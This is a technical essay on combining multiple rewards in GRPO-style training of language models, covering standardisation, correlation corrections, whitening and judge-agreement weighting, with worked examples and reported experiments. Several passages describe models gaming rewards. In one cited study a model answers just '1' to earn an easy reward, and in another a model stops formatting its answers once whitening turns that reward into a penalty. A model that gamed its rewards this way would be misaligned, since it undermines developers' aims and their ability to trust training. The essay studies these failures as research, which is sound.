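| 10% | 1 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Suppose the model earns one reward 1% of the time and another 50% of the time. DVAO gives the more common reward five times the weight of the rarer one, while SAW gives the rarer one ten times the weight of the more common one. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) proposes another statistic, how often the answers in a group differ on a reward at all.

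These rules are strategies for choosing what to practise next, and they can work well or badly regardless of what the skills are worth. But the choice of strategy also affects which answers training reinforces. Suppose a model earns 90% of the available format reward and 50% of the correctness reward, and one of its answers is one standard deviation above average on format and half a standard deviation below average on correctness. With γ at 0, the answer's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so training reinforces it. With γ at 1, the advantage is 0.1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.15, so training discourages it. By a formula in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, the sign changes at γ = 0.43. Somebody has to choose γ, and the scores don't determine which side of 0.43 is right.

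A small spread is just as ambiguous. If safety scores barely vary on a prompt about baking bread, safety may be unimportant there. If they barely vary on a prompt about mixing cleaning products, the current model may already be answering safely, even though safety matters a great deal. The standard deviation could be the same in both cases. If a developer permanently gave safety a low weight because of the second case, little would stop the model from becoming less safe later.

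### Dividing by the spread and multiplying it back

GDPO adds up the standardised rewards, with weights if the developer wants them. It then subtracts the average of these sums over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the advantages from growing as the developer includes more rewards.

DVAO skips the batch step and gives each standardised reward a weight of

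wₖσₖ / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₙσₙ)

where wₖ is the weight the developer chose for reward k and σₖ is that reward's standard deviation within the group. Standardising has already divided reward k by σₖ, so the σₖ in the top line of the weight cancels out. This leaves

Aᵢ = (sum over k of wₖ(rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ))) / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₙσₙ)

Jiang and colleagues use this form of the advantage in a proof. The numerator is the answer's ordinary weighted sum minus the group's average weighted sum, and the denominator is the same for every answer to the prompt. For any one prompt, DVAO and plain GRPO therefore both rank the answers exactly as the plain weighted sum does. Both methods divide the same numerator, GRPO by the standard deviation of the total and DVAO by the weighted sum of the separate standard deviations.

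So DVAO gives high-variance rewards more weight only relative to GDPO. Within a prompt, it keeps the same exchange rate between rewards as simply adding them, and that rate comes from the developer's weights and the rewards' scales. Jiang and colleagues call DVAO "hyperparameter-free", although its formula contains the weights wₖ. They set these weights equal by default and, in one experiment, varied the accuracy weight from 0.1 to 0.9.

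CorrGRPO, by Hu and colleagues, also changes only the denominator. It divides the centred total by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. Hu and colleagues leave the numerator unchanged to preserve the weights that the developer chose.

The table applies these formulas to the four answers scored for helpfulness, correctness and safety, with all the developer's weights at 1.

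| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total minus average total | 0.60 | 0.34 | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| GRPO (divides by 0.49) | 1.22 | 0.69 | −0.61 | −1.30 |
| DVAO (divides by 0.56) | 1.07 | 0.61 | −0.54 | −1.14 |
| CorrGRPO (divides by 1.34) | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.22 | −0.48 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 1.09 | 1.06 | 0.05 | −2.20 |

The rows for GRPO, DVAO and CorrGRPO are multiples of the first row. GDPO's row isn't, because GDPO divides each reward by a different number. One point of safety offsets 7.5 points of helpfulness under GDPO and one point under the other methods. As a result, GDPO slightly reinforces C, the safest answer, while the others discourage it.

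### Is scaling only a matter of learning speed?

An engineer could object that these formulas have nothing to do with values. On this view, dividing by a standard deviation is like choosing a step size, which affects how fast and how steadily the model learns, while the rewards determine what it learns. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) analyses the division in GRPO as a way to adapt each step to the curvature of the objective.

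There is good evidence that a reward's spread affects training speed. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how long standard training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the reward's variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is.

They then put the scores from several reward models on a common scale and trained a language model with each. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. The others had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked about 59–66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model improved true quality less than training with some of the less accurate ones. Across the reward models, the improvement in true quality after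 one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers.

But a fast-rising score is useful only if the score is accurate. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's score the most, but true quality didn't rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate. Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward model can have a high variance for one language model and a low variance for another. If variance measured how much a reward should count, the importance of safety would depend on which language model the developer was training.

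The engineer is right about any factor that applies to all the answers to a prompt. DVAO and CorrGRPO are examples, and they show that such factors can affect performance. Averaged over four coding benchmarks, Hu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model passed all the tests on 51.5% of problems, compared with 47.3% under plain GRPO. Both methods use the same exchange rates within each prompt, so the gain must come from something else. Hu and colleagues add that the model's behaviour still depends on the objectives and weights the developer selects.

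The engineer is wrong about a separate factor for each reward. Suppose one answer is correct but too long, and another is short but wrong. With weights of 1, their totals are equal. If 2 of the 16 answers in the group are correct and 8 are short, GDPO's sums are 1.6 for the correct answer and 0.6 for the short one. If instead 8 are correct and 14 are short, the sums are −1.6 and −0.6, so the short, wrong answer now ranks higher, although neither answer has changed. *BalCapRL* describes this sensitivity as an advantage, since separate standardising preserves "finer-grained optimization information" that the total discards. It does preserve information, but it also ranks one answer above another when the two are equally good under the developer's weights.

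A factor that applies to a whole prompt can't change the ranking of answers to that prompt, but it can still matter because one model learns from all the prompts together. Suppose the answers to a cooking question differ only in helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the answers to a medical question differ only in safety, with a standard deviation of 0.036. If we subtract the mean without dividing, the cooking question produces advantages 7.5 times as large. GRPO and DVAO make the advantages equal in size, so they boost safety across these prompts just as GDPO does within a single prompt. CorrGRPO leaves the ratio at 7.5 because its denominator is 1 when only one reward varies. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their factor can change how much each prompt contributes to the batch.

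Even with a single reward, the factor affects how much gains on different prompts count, as well as speed. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward maximises a rescaled version of the chance of success on each prompt. This rescaled value still rises with the chance of success, p. With large groups, its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so an extra percentage point of success counts about five times as much on a prompt where the model succeeds 1% of the time as on one where it succeeds half the time.

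*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a more serious effect in models trained to predict the outcomes of random events. GRPO made them extremely overconfident, but they were well calibrated when GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation. To see how this can happen, suppose an experiment works 70% of the time and a model gets a score that rewards honest probabilities. Each success pushes the model's prediction up and each failure pushes it down. Without the division, the pushes balance at 70%. With it, every push is about the same size, so in 100 trials the 70 upward pushes outweigh the 30 downward ones whatever the current prediction is, and the model moves towards certainty.

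Standardising rewards can also cancel a weight that the developer chose. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents with a main reward for success and a small extra reward, multiplied by a coefficient λ. When every attempt at a task failed, the attempts differed mainly in the extra reward. Standardising the total then divided λ times the differences by λ times their standard deviation, so λ cancelled. The team tried values of λ over a tenfold range, and training collapsed every time.

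### Short answers that were mostly wrong

Jiang and colleagues tested DVAO on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each reward was either 0 or 1, and the two had equal weights. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

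| Method | 4B: correct | 4B: within limit | 8B: correct | 8B: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| GRPO, correctness reward only | 39.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| GRPO on the weighted sum | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Each reward standardised, no batch step | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

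With GDPO, both models learned to keep their answers short but became much worse at mathematics than before training. Dividing each reward by its spread does favour the length reward here. If every prompt had the smaller model's average success rates before training, meeting the length limit would count about 1.5 times as much as being correct. Once 99% of answers met the limit, it would count more than four times as much. But standardising alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because the method in the row above GDPO in the table also standardises each reward, and its accuracy is almost the same as that of the plain weighted sum.

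The batch step can't have changed the exchange rate either, according to Liu and colleagues' formula. The standardised rewards average zero for each prompt, so they also average zero over the batch, and the step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. The remaining possible explanations are the size of the updates, implementation details, and chance. GDPO did well in a separate test on calling software tools. With the larger model, its accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 44.3% for standardising without the batch step.

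DVAO beat the weighted sum by 42.2% to 39.0% on the smaller model, but not by finding better weights for correctness and length within a prompt, because the two methods rank the answers to each prompt identically. DVAO also shrinks the advantages on prompts where the rewards conflict. Suppose 7 of 16 answers are correct but long, 8 are wrong but short, and one is both correct and short. The answer that is both correct and short gets an advantage of 3.9 under GRPO with the weighted sum and 0.9 under DVAO. Smaller updates on such prompts may have made training steadier, as Jiang and colleagues argue.

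Liu and colleagues report no collapse in their own experiments. Their token limit was also 4,000, but they trained a version of the 4-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, and they used different problems and larger batches. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, GDPO scored 56.9% and plain GRPO 54.6%. Only 0.1% of answers were too long with GDPO, compared with 2.5% with GRPO. They also found that training sometimes failed *without* the batch step. The same formula did well in one setting and badly in another, so it is hard to treat its weights as correct in general.

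Even in these more favourable results, training with GDPO shortened the model's answers but made them less accurate. Before training, the model solved 63.7% of the AIME problems, though 71.3% of its answers were too long. Training lowered its accuracy by almost seven percentage points. We can't tell from the scores whether that was a good trade.

### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is right

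One way to prioritize correctness is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model and found that lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. On AIME, the rate moved by at most 1.3 percentage points under GDPO. It clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

The difficulty of the problems helps explain why, since an easy reward has more influence than its weight suggests. Suppose the model can either reply briefly and get the answer wrong, or reason at length and sometimes get it right. A brief reply always earns the length weight, whereas long reasoning earns the correctness weight of 1 only when it succeeds. With a length weight of 1, a brief reply earns more on average on every problem the model might get wrong. If the length weight is halved, long reasoning earns more only on problems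 the model solves more than half the time. For a problem it solves 10% of the time, the length weight has to fall below 0.1 before long reasoning earns more.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for a simplified model of GRPO. If a method treats two pass-or-fail rewards alike and one is easier to earn, training converges on the behaviour that earns the easy one, even if the model starts out favouring the other. In their experiments, lowering the weight of the easy reward delayed this collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. Standardising each reward, as MO-GRPO does, didn't prevent it either. One model learned to reply with just the number 1 when asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, which is 4.

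What worked for Liu and colleagues was to change the reward itself, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With weights of 1, the totals are:

| Answer | Separate rewards | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Right and long | 1 | 1 |
| Right and short | 2 | 2 |

The condition changes only the total for the short, wrong answer. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training. The share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Lowering the length weight also began to steadily increase the number of long answers, as expected.

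Counting length only for correct answers also removes a source of instability. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that when every answer in a group is wrong and the model loses points for length, the rewards differ only because of length. Standardising turns these differences into full-sized advantages, which can start a feedback loop in which answers keep getting shorter.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practitioners' training logs, draws the same lesson from four failed variants of GDPO: extra rewards should depend on correctness instead of being standardised alongside it. The logs are weak evidence against standardising because one run crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory.

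Making the length reward conditional on accuracy is a value judgment, because it treats a short, wrong answer as no better than a long, wrong one. Most people would agree with that for a competition problem. For a flood warning that has to fit into a text message, a developer might instead reward accuracy only if the message is short enough to send. The scores could be identical in both cases, so the developer has to choose the condition based on what the answers are for. Anyone who disagrees can see the rule and object to it, which is harder when the priority comes from a ratio of standard deviations that changes with every prompt.

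Li and colleagues try to automate even this choice. They first train the model briefly on each reward alone and measure how far its behaviour shifts. The reward that causes the smallest shift becomes the anchor, and the others count only when an answer satisfies the anchor. They reason that rewards with easy shortcuts cause large shifts. When one of the rewards was for brevity, the model trained with this method solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when trained on the sum of the rewards.

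The method picked correctness as the anchor in every setting tested. That counts as a success because the researchers had already decided that correctness was the primary goal. A small shift can also mean the model already does what is rewarded. If a model is helpful but often unsafe, a good safety reward should change its behaviour a lot, and this rule could then make helpfulness the anchor.

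## Does correlation mean that rewards are counted twice?

Rules based on spread treat each reward separately, so they don't account for overlap between rewards. If two rewards tend to rise and fall together, the variation they share is counted twice in the sum. CRITIC lowers the weights of correlated criteria for this reason. Whitening goes further and removes the correlation before the rewards are added. Whether either correction is right depends on why the rewards are correlated and what the developer intended the weights to represent.

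### The case for a discount

In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration. The dean standardises the three scores and weights them equally. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and zero with publications. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the others, so a researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research. To give all three the same correlation with the total, the dean would have to put 46% of the weight on publications and 27% on each of the others.

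Similar problems arise with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks one by one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the effects of longer hours. One answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, but a less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare this to a doctor who orders two blood tests, CRP and ESR. Both rise with inflammation, so two high results aren't two independent pieces of evidence. In their theory, each criterion is a noisy vote on which of two answers is better. They derive an upper limit on the chance that the weighted vote picks the wrong answer, and this limit falls as the following ratio rises:

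(sum over k of wₖμₖ)² / (variance of the weighted errors)

Here μₖ is how strongly criterion k tends to favour the better answer. Correlated errors increase the variance because they don't cancel out. Shen and colleagues can't measure μₖ without knowing which answers are better, so they remove the correlations and weight the results equally.

They tested these weights against known preferences, with GPT-4o as the judge. On a large set of human choices, the weights picked the preferred answer 73.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for equal weights and 72.6% for weights that a language model assigned. On JudgeBench, a harder test, the corresponding figures were 73.3%, 70.0% and 72.4%. The lead over the language model's weights there was only about three of 350 pairs.

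This is good evidence that discounting correlated criteria can be a factual correction. But the theory assumes that each pair has one correct verdict and that the criteria are evidence about it. Shen and colleagues also recommend the method only when no criterion is much more important than the rest. And their theory concerns correlated errors, but they estimate correlations from the scores, which don't distinguish shared mistakes from agreement between criteria that are both right.

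Yang and colleagues compared the same whitened weights with importance weights, which they derived by asking a language model which of each pair of criteria mattered more. Averaged over six benchmarks, equal weights picked the preferred answer 73.0% of the time, whitened weights 74.7% and importance weights 75.7%. When they trained three models with each set of weights, whitening beat equal weights on 13 of 15 measures, and importance weights beat whitening on all 15. Yang and colleagues tuned two settings of their own method for each benchmark, which may have helped it. Still, the results suggest that judgments of importance add something that correcting for overlap does not.

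### Rewards that move together but matter separately

Fever and pain usually occur together, so a doctor diagnosing an infection should treat them as overlapping evidence. But the doctor should count both when assessing how much the patient is suffering. Many rewards should likewise each be counted even if they are correlated, because the developer wants each quality for its own sake.

Rewards can also be correlated because the current model tends to do well on both or badly on both. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions, and when it understands a question, its answer is usually both correct and safe. 45 answers are both, 45 are neither, 5 are only correct and 5 are only safe, which gives a correlation of 0.8. A later version gives 81 answers that are both, 1 that is neither, 9 that are only correct and 9 that are only safe, and the correlation is now zero. A rule that gives correlated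 rewards less weight would reduce the weight of correctness and safety relative to, say, brevity for the first model but not for the second, even though an unsafe answer is just as harmful from either.

Developers sometimes create the correlation on purpose. Hu and colleagues apply overlapping checks to programs, including easier ones meant to give the model feedback when it can't yet pass every test. Giving the easier checks less weight because they overlap with the others would weaken that feedback.

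The OECD handbook warns about double counting, but it also says adjusting weights for "apparent redundancy" can be dangerous. In an index of business readiness for the internet, the share of firms using the internet correlated at 0.88 with the share that had a website. These could be two measures of one quality or two different steps in adopting technology. The handbook says analysts have to examine what the indicators measure, as well as their correlation, to decide which.

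### How whitening works

Olaleye and colleagues apply whitening to GRPO-style training in a method called WAS-PO. It standardises each reward over the whole training batch and estimates the correlations between the rewards. It then converts them into the same number of uncorrelated components, each with a standard deviation of 1, and applies the developer's weights to those components.

Take the first medical model, with its correlation of 0.8, and suppose the developer gives correctness a weight of 1.0 and safety a weight of 0.3. After standardising, a pass on either reward is +1 and a fail is −1. The components are

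- correctness component = 1.49 × correctness − 0.75 × safety
- safety component = 1.49 × safety − 0.75 × correctness

Each reward equals 0.89 times its own component plus 0.45 times the other one. An ordinary weighted sum of the rewards therefore gives the correctness component a weight of 1.0 × 0.89 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 1.03 and the safety component a weight of 1.0 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.89 = 0.72. The developer chose weights with a ratio of more than 3 to 1, but the weights on the components have a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. Olaleye and colleagues base their method on this result. Whitening restores weights of 1.0 and 0.3 on the components.

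It does this by changing the weights on the rewards themselves. Substituting the two formulas above into 1.0 × correctness component + 0.3 × safety component gives

1.27 × correctness − 0.30 × safety

The weight on safety has changed from +0.3 to −0.30. A correct but unsafe answer now scores 1.57, while a correct and safe one scores 0.97. The weight is negative because the correctness component subtracts 0.75 times safety, and the lightly weighted safety component adds back only 0.45 times safety.

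There are also many ways to whiten the same rewards. Olaleye and colleagues use the one that keeps each component as close as possible to its own reward. Another common method, based on the Cholesky decomposition, gives results that depend on the order in which the developer lists the rewards. In this example, it gives safety a weight of +0.50 in one order and −1.03 in the other.

Even when two rewards really are duplicates, this kind of whitening removes only part of the double counting. In the earlier example, two nearly identical helpfulness models and an unrelated safety model all have weights of 1. Whitening reduces each helpfulness weight to about 0.71, so helpfulness as a whole counts 1.41 times as much as safety instead of twice as much.

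### Three readings of a weight

Olaleye and colleagues say the right method depends on what the weights are meant to weigh. They don't claim that their calculation proves an ordinary sum wrong. They describe three possibilities for what the weights weigh, and the table applies each one to the medical model.

| What 1.0 and 0.3 are meant to set | Resulting weight on correctness | Resulting weight on safety | Preferred correct answer |
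|---|---|---|---|
| The weight of each reward in the sum | 1.0 | 0.3 | The safe one |
| The weight of each uncorrelated component | 1.27 | −0.30 | The unsafe one |
| The covariance of the total with each reward | 2.11 | −1.39 | The unsafe one |

If the weights apply to the rewards themselves, the developer can add the rewards without correcting for correlation. Olaleye and colleagues instead apply the weights to the components. They argue that a weight of 0.3 on an answer's length shouldn't grow just because length rises with accuracy.

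They mention the covariance reading but don't pursue it. Under this reading, each weight sets how closely the total should follow its reward. A total that consists only of correctness already has a covariance of 0.8 with safety, more than the 0.3 the developer asked for, so the method has to subtract safety to bring it down. With two rewards, this happens whenever the correlation is greater than the smaller weight divided by the larger. Paruolo and colleagues found the same problem with published indices. When they worked out which weights would give each indicator its stated importance, correlations often made this impossible without negative weights.

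All three rows use the same scores and the same correlation of 0.8. They differ only in what the developer meant by "0.3", so more data on the model's answers can't show which row is right. The developer could settle it by deciding whether a safe correct answer is better than an unsafe correct one.

When a panel sets the weights, its method usually settles whether correlated rewards are counted twice. Swing weights, for example, set an exchange rate between the rewards themselves, so they need no correction for correlation. If two rewards turn out to measure the same quality, the panel can divide that quality's points between them.

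### When whitening reverses a reward

For two rewards, we can work out exactly when whitening makes a weight negative. Let z₁ and z₂ be standardised rewards with weights a > b > 0 and correlation ρ. Their weighted sum can be split into a part that depends on what the rewards have in common and a part that depends on how they differ:

az₁ + bz₂ = ((a + b)/2)(z₁ + z₂) + ((a − b)/2)(z₁ − z₂)

The variance of z₁ + z₂ is 2(1 + ρ), and the variance of z₁ − z₂ is 2(1 − ρ). Whitening makes these variances equal by dividing the common part by √(1 + ρ) and the difference part by √(1 − ρ). The new weight on z₂ is therefore

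(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

This is negative when the second term is larger than the first. Both terms are positive, so we can square them and rearrange:

(a − b)²(1 + ρ) > (a + b)²(1 − ρ)

ρ × ((a − b)² + (a + b)²) > (a + b)² − (a − b)²

2ρ(a² + b²) > 4ab

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.09, or 0.55. With 1.0 and 0.5 it is 0.80, and with 1.0 and 0.1 it is 0.20. The less weight a developer gives to the lighter reward, the lower the correlation at which whitening turns that reward into a penalty. With equal weights the difference part is zero, so no reversal occurs.

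If the two rewards have unequal weights before whitening, their whitened weights approach equal size and opposite sign as the correlation approaches 1. Training then optimizes the difference between the rewards. If both rewards are meant to measure the same quality, that difference is mostly error, so whitening works worst when the double counting is most obvious.

### A model that stopped formatting its answers

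Olaleye and colleagues saw a reversal when they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They prompted the model to end with "The answer is:" and a number. An accuracy reward with a weight of 1.0 checked the number, and a format reward with a weight of 0.3 checked for the requested phrase or a boxed answer. The format reward counted only if the answer was correct. They trained the model for 500 steps, with three random seeds for each method.

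Making one reward depend on the other created a very high correlation. At step 10, about 68% of answers under WAS-PO were correct, and nearly all of those were also formatted. This implies a correlation of about 0.98, far above the threshold of 0.55. At 0.98, the whitened weights are 2.94 on accuracy and −2.01 on format. Given these weights and the pass rates at step 10, a correct but unformatted answer scored about three times as far above a wrong answer as a correct, formatted answer did.

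| Step | WAS-PO: accuracy | WAS-PO: format | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The model could easily drop the formatting because the program that checked its answers used the last number in the text when it found no formatted answer. As the model dropped the formatting, the correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50. But WAS-PO estimates the correlation with a moving average that gives each new batch a weight of only 1%, so its estimate probably stayed above the threshold until at least step 58, and the penalty on formatting continued.

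The overall training score is the weighted sum of the two rewards, averaged over all 500 steps. It was 0.82 for WAS-PO and 1.05 for both GDPO and plain GRPO, out of a possible 1.3. Both rewards measured what they were supposed to, so the failure came from the way WAS-PO combined them. Developers add a format reward to train a model to follow the format, and this developer had already indicated that aim by giving the reward a positive weight of 0.3.

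### Better training scores without better answers

The same model did better with whitening when Olaleye and colleagues trained it to call software tools. The main reward was for calling the right function with the right arguments. They added rewards for format, length and structure, which again counted only if the main reward was above zero. The weights were 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They then tested the trained models on 500 new prompts.

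| Rewards | Training score: GDPO | Training score: WAS-PO | Accuracy on new prompts: GDPO | Accuracy on new prompts: WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, format | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Accuracy, format, length | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| All four | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

WAS-PO had the higher training score for all seven seeds with three rewards and for all three seeds with four rewards. Its accuracy on new prompts was slightly lower with two, three and four rewards. The difference could be due to chance with two or three rewards, and only two seeds have test results with four.

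The higher training scores don't show that whitening applied the intended weights. The training score multiplies the original rewards by 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which assumes that the weights apply to the rewards themselves. If they do, no whitening is needed. WAS-PO effectively gave those rewards different weights, including a negative one for length when calculated from the average correlations.

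The gain may not come from whitening, because WAS-PO also standardises over the whole batch, while GDPO first does so within each prompt. Olaleye and colleagues separated the effects of whitening and batch-wide standardising only for two rewards. On three seeds, the training score was 0.965 with batch-wide standardising alone, 0.972 with whitening added and 0.986 with GDPO. They suggest that WAS-PO's higher scores with more rewards may come partly from GDPO magnifying tiny differences in length, but they haven't tested this.

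The estimated correlation between format and length reached 1.000 in these runs, higher than in the mathematics experiment, yet no reward collapsed. Among answers that earned any credit for accuracy, the length reward could vary only between 0.61 and about 0.76, so the model had little to gain by lowering it. In the mathematics experiment, the model could lose the whole format reward without getting any answers wrong. The danger therefore depends on how easily the model can lower the reversed reward, which the correlations don't measure.

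### Untested safeguards

Olaleye and colleagues recommend monitoring the whitened weights during training. They suggest replacing any negative weight with zero, or returning to an ordinary sum if a negatively weighted reward keeps falling. They have tested neither idea, and they can't say how negative a weight has to be before it causes trouble. In the mathematics run that failed, the negative weight was 0.69 times the size of the largest positive one. The tool-calling runs didn't fail, although the ratios calculated from their highest correlations were larger, at 0.82 and 1.01.

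Replacing negative weights with zero would have stopped WAS-PO from penalizing good formatting in the mathematics experiment, but good formatting would still have gone unrewarded. It also relies on the judgment that a reward should never count against an answer, which is sensible for safety but depends on knowing what the reward is for. Olaleye and colleagues ran no experiments with safety rewards or learned reward models, but they warn that whitening could train a model to become less safe if safety has the smaller weight of two highly correlated rewards. They advise against whitening a safety reward unless its final weight can't be negative.

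A developer can also respond to correlation without changing the exchange rates. Hu and colleagues use correlation only to set the size of each update, which shrinks when the rewards are strongly correlated. In their own tool-calling tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 61.0% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for plain GRPO.

Olaleye and colleagues advise merging rewards that nearly duplicate each other or leaving them unwhitened. Merging makes sense for two reward models that both measure helpfulness, because the developer can average them and give the result one weight. Merging correctness and safety would be a mistake in the medical example, where their correlation of 0.8 came from a model that often failed at both.

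## Can agreement among reward models show which to trust?

CRITIC and whitening give a reward less influence when it agrees with the others, while another family of methods gives it more. These methods combine several judges (reward models, or language models prompted to grade answers) when there are no correct answers to check them against. They estimate each judge's reliability from how often it agrees with the rest, and weight it accordingly. The first principal component also favours rewards that move together, but the judge-combining methods have a statistical argument for doing so.

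### Three judges and no answer key

Suppose three judges each mark a set of mathematics answers as right (+1) or wrong (−1). Half the answers are right, but nobody knows which. Judge 1 is correct 90% of the time, judge 2 80% and judge 3 60%, whether the answer is right or wrong. Their mistakes are independent, so judge 2 is no more likely to misjudge an answer when judge 1 has misjudged it.

Good judges then agree with each other more than bad ones do. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are correct (0.9 × 0.8) or both are mistaken (0.1 × 0.2), which adds up to 74% of the time. Judges 2 and 3 agree only 56% of the time.

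Let u be a judge's reliability, the share of answers it judges correctly minus the share it misjudges. The three reliabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. On right answers, judge 1's average vote is +0.8 and judge 2's is +0.6. On wrong answers, the averages are −0.8 and −0.6. Because the mistakes are independent, the average product of the two votes is the product of these averages, which is 0.48 in both cases. Each judge's votes average zero overall, so 0.48 is also the covariance of the two votes. The same reasoning applies to every pair:

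c₁₂ = u₁u₂ = 0.48

c₁₃ = u₁u₃ = 0.16

c₂₃ = u₂u₃ = 0.12

An analyst who doesn't know the reliabilities can still calculate the three covariances from the votes, and then solve for each reliability:

(c₁₂ × c₁₃) / c₂₃ = (u₁u₂ × u₁u₃) / (u₂u₃) = u₁²

This gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so u₁ is 0.8 and judge 1's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation for the other two judges gives a u₂ of 0.6 and a u₃ of 0.2.

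*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more general version, which Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger published in 2015. It multiplies every u in the equations by √(1 − b²), where b is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. When 80% of the answers are right, b is 0.6 and the multiplier is 0.8. The analyst can work out b by also looking at how three judges' votes vary together.

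By Bayes' rule, each judge's vote should then have a weight equal to the log-odds that the judge is correct. The weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41, so judge 1 outweighs the other two combined. The weighted vote is correct 90% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a simple majority.

The table compares these weights, rescaled to sum to one, with the ones CRITIC would compute from the same votes.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
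|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Weight from agreement | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| CRITIC weight | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

CRITIC gives the most weight to the judge whose votes are closest to random, because it treats disagreement as new information, while the agreement method treats it as error. The votes don't show which method is right, since that depends on whether the judges are measuring one thing or several.

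### When two judges share a mistake

The derivation assumes that a single hidden truth lies behind all the votes, that the judges' errors are independent given that truth, and that most judges do better than chance. It needs the last assumption because squaring removes the sign. Judges who were correct 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would produce the same three covariances as judges who were correct 90%, 80% and 60% of the time.

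Small departures from independence can badly distort the weights. Suppose judges 2 and 3 sometimes err for the same reason. Their accuracies are still 80% and 60%, but both are wrong on 12.5% of answers instead of 8%. Their covariance rises from 0.12 to 0.30, and the formula now estimates the three judges' accuracies at 75%, 97% and 66%. Judge 2 gets enough weight to decide every answer, so the weighted vote is correct only 80% of the time, while a simple majority would be correct 84% of the time.

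### Choosing among a hundred answers

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) used agreement to pick the best of many answers in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, and 33 reward models and language-model judges scored them. Their system, Weaver, turns each score into a yes-or-no vote and discards the weakest scorers. It estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often each pair agrees, assuming their errors are independent, and picks the answer most likely to be right.

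Weaver needs labels, meaning the correct answers, for 1% of the test questions (about 5 to 10 questions) to estimate what share of all answers are right. The team also tried fitting separate models to easy and hard questions, sorted by the share of answers that were right, which would seem to take more labels. But 1% is far too few labels to learn the weights themselves. When the team fitted weights directly to that many labelled questions, accuracy was 20.1% lower on average than with all the labels.

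Weaver picked a correct answer for 87.7% of questions on average, compared with 72.2% for taking the most common final answer and 68.4% for taking the first answer. A perfect selector would have reached 91.9%. Lee and colleagues later reran Weaver's code and reported typos in the published tables. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they got 64.1% instead of 72.1%. That would lower Weaver's average to about 85.7%, still far above the simpler methods.

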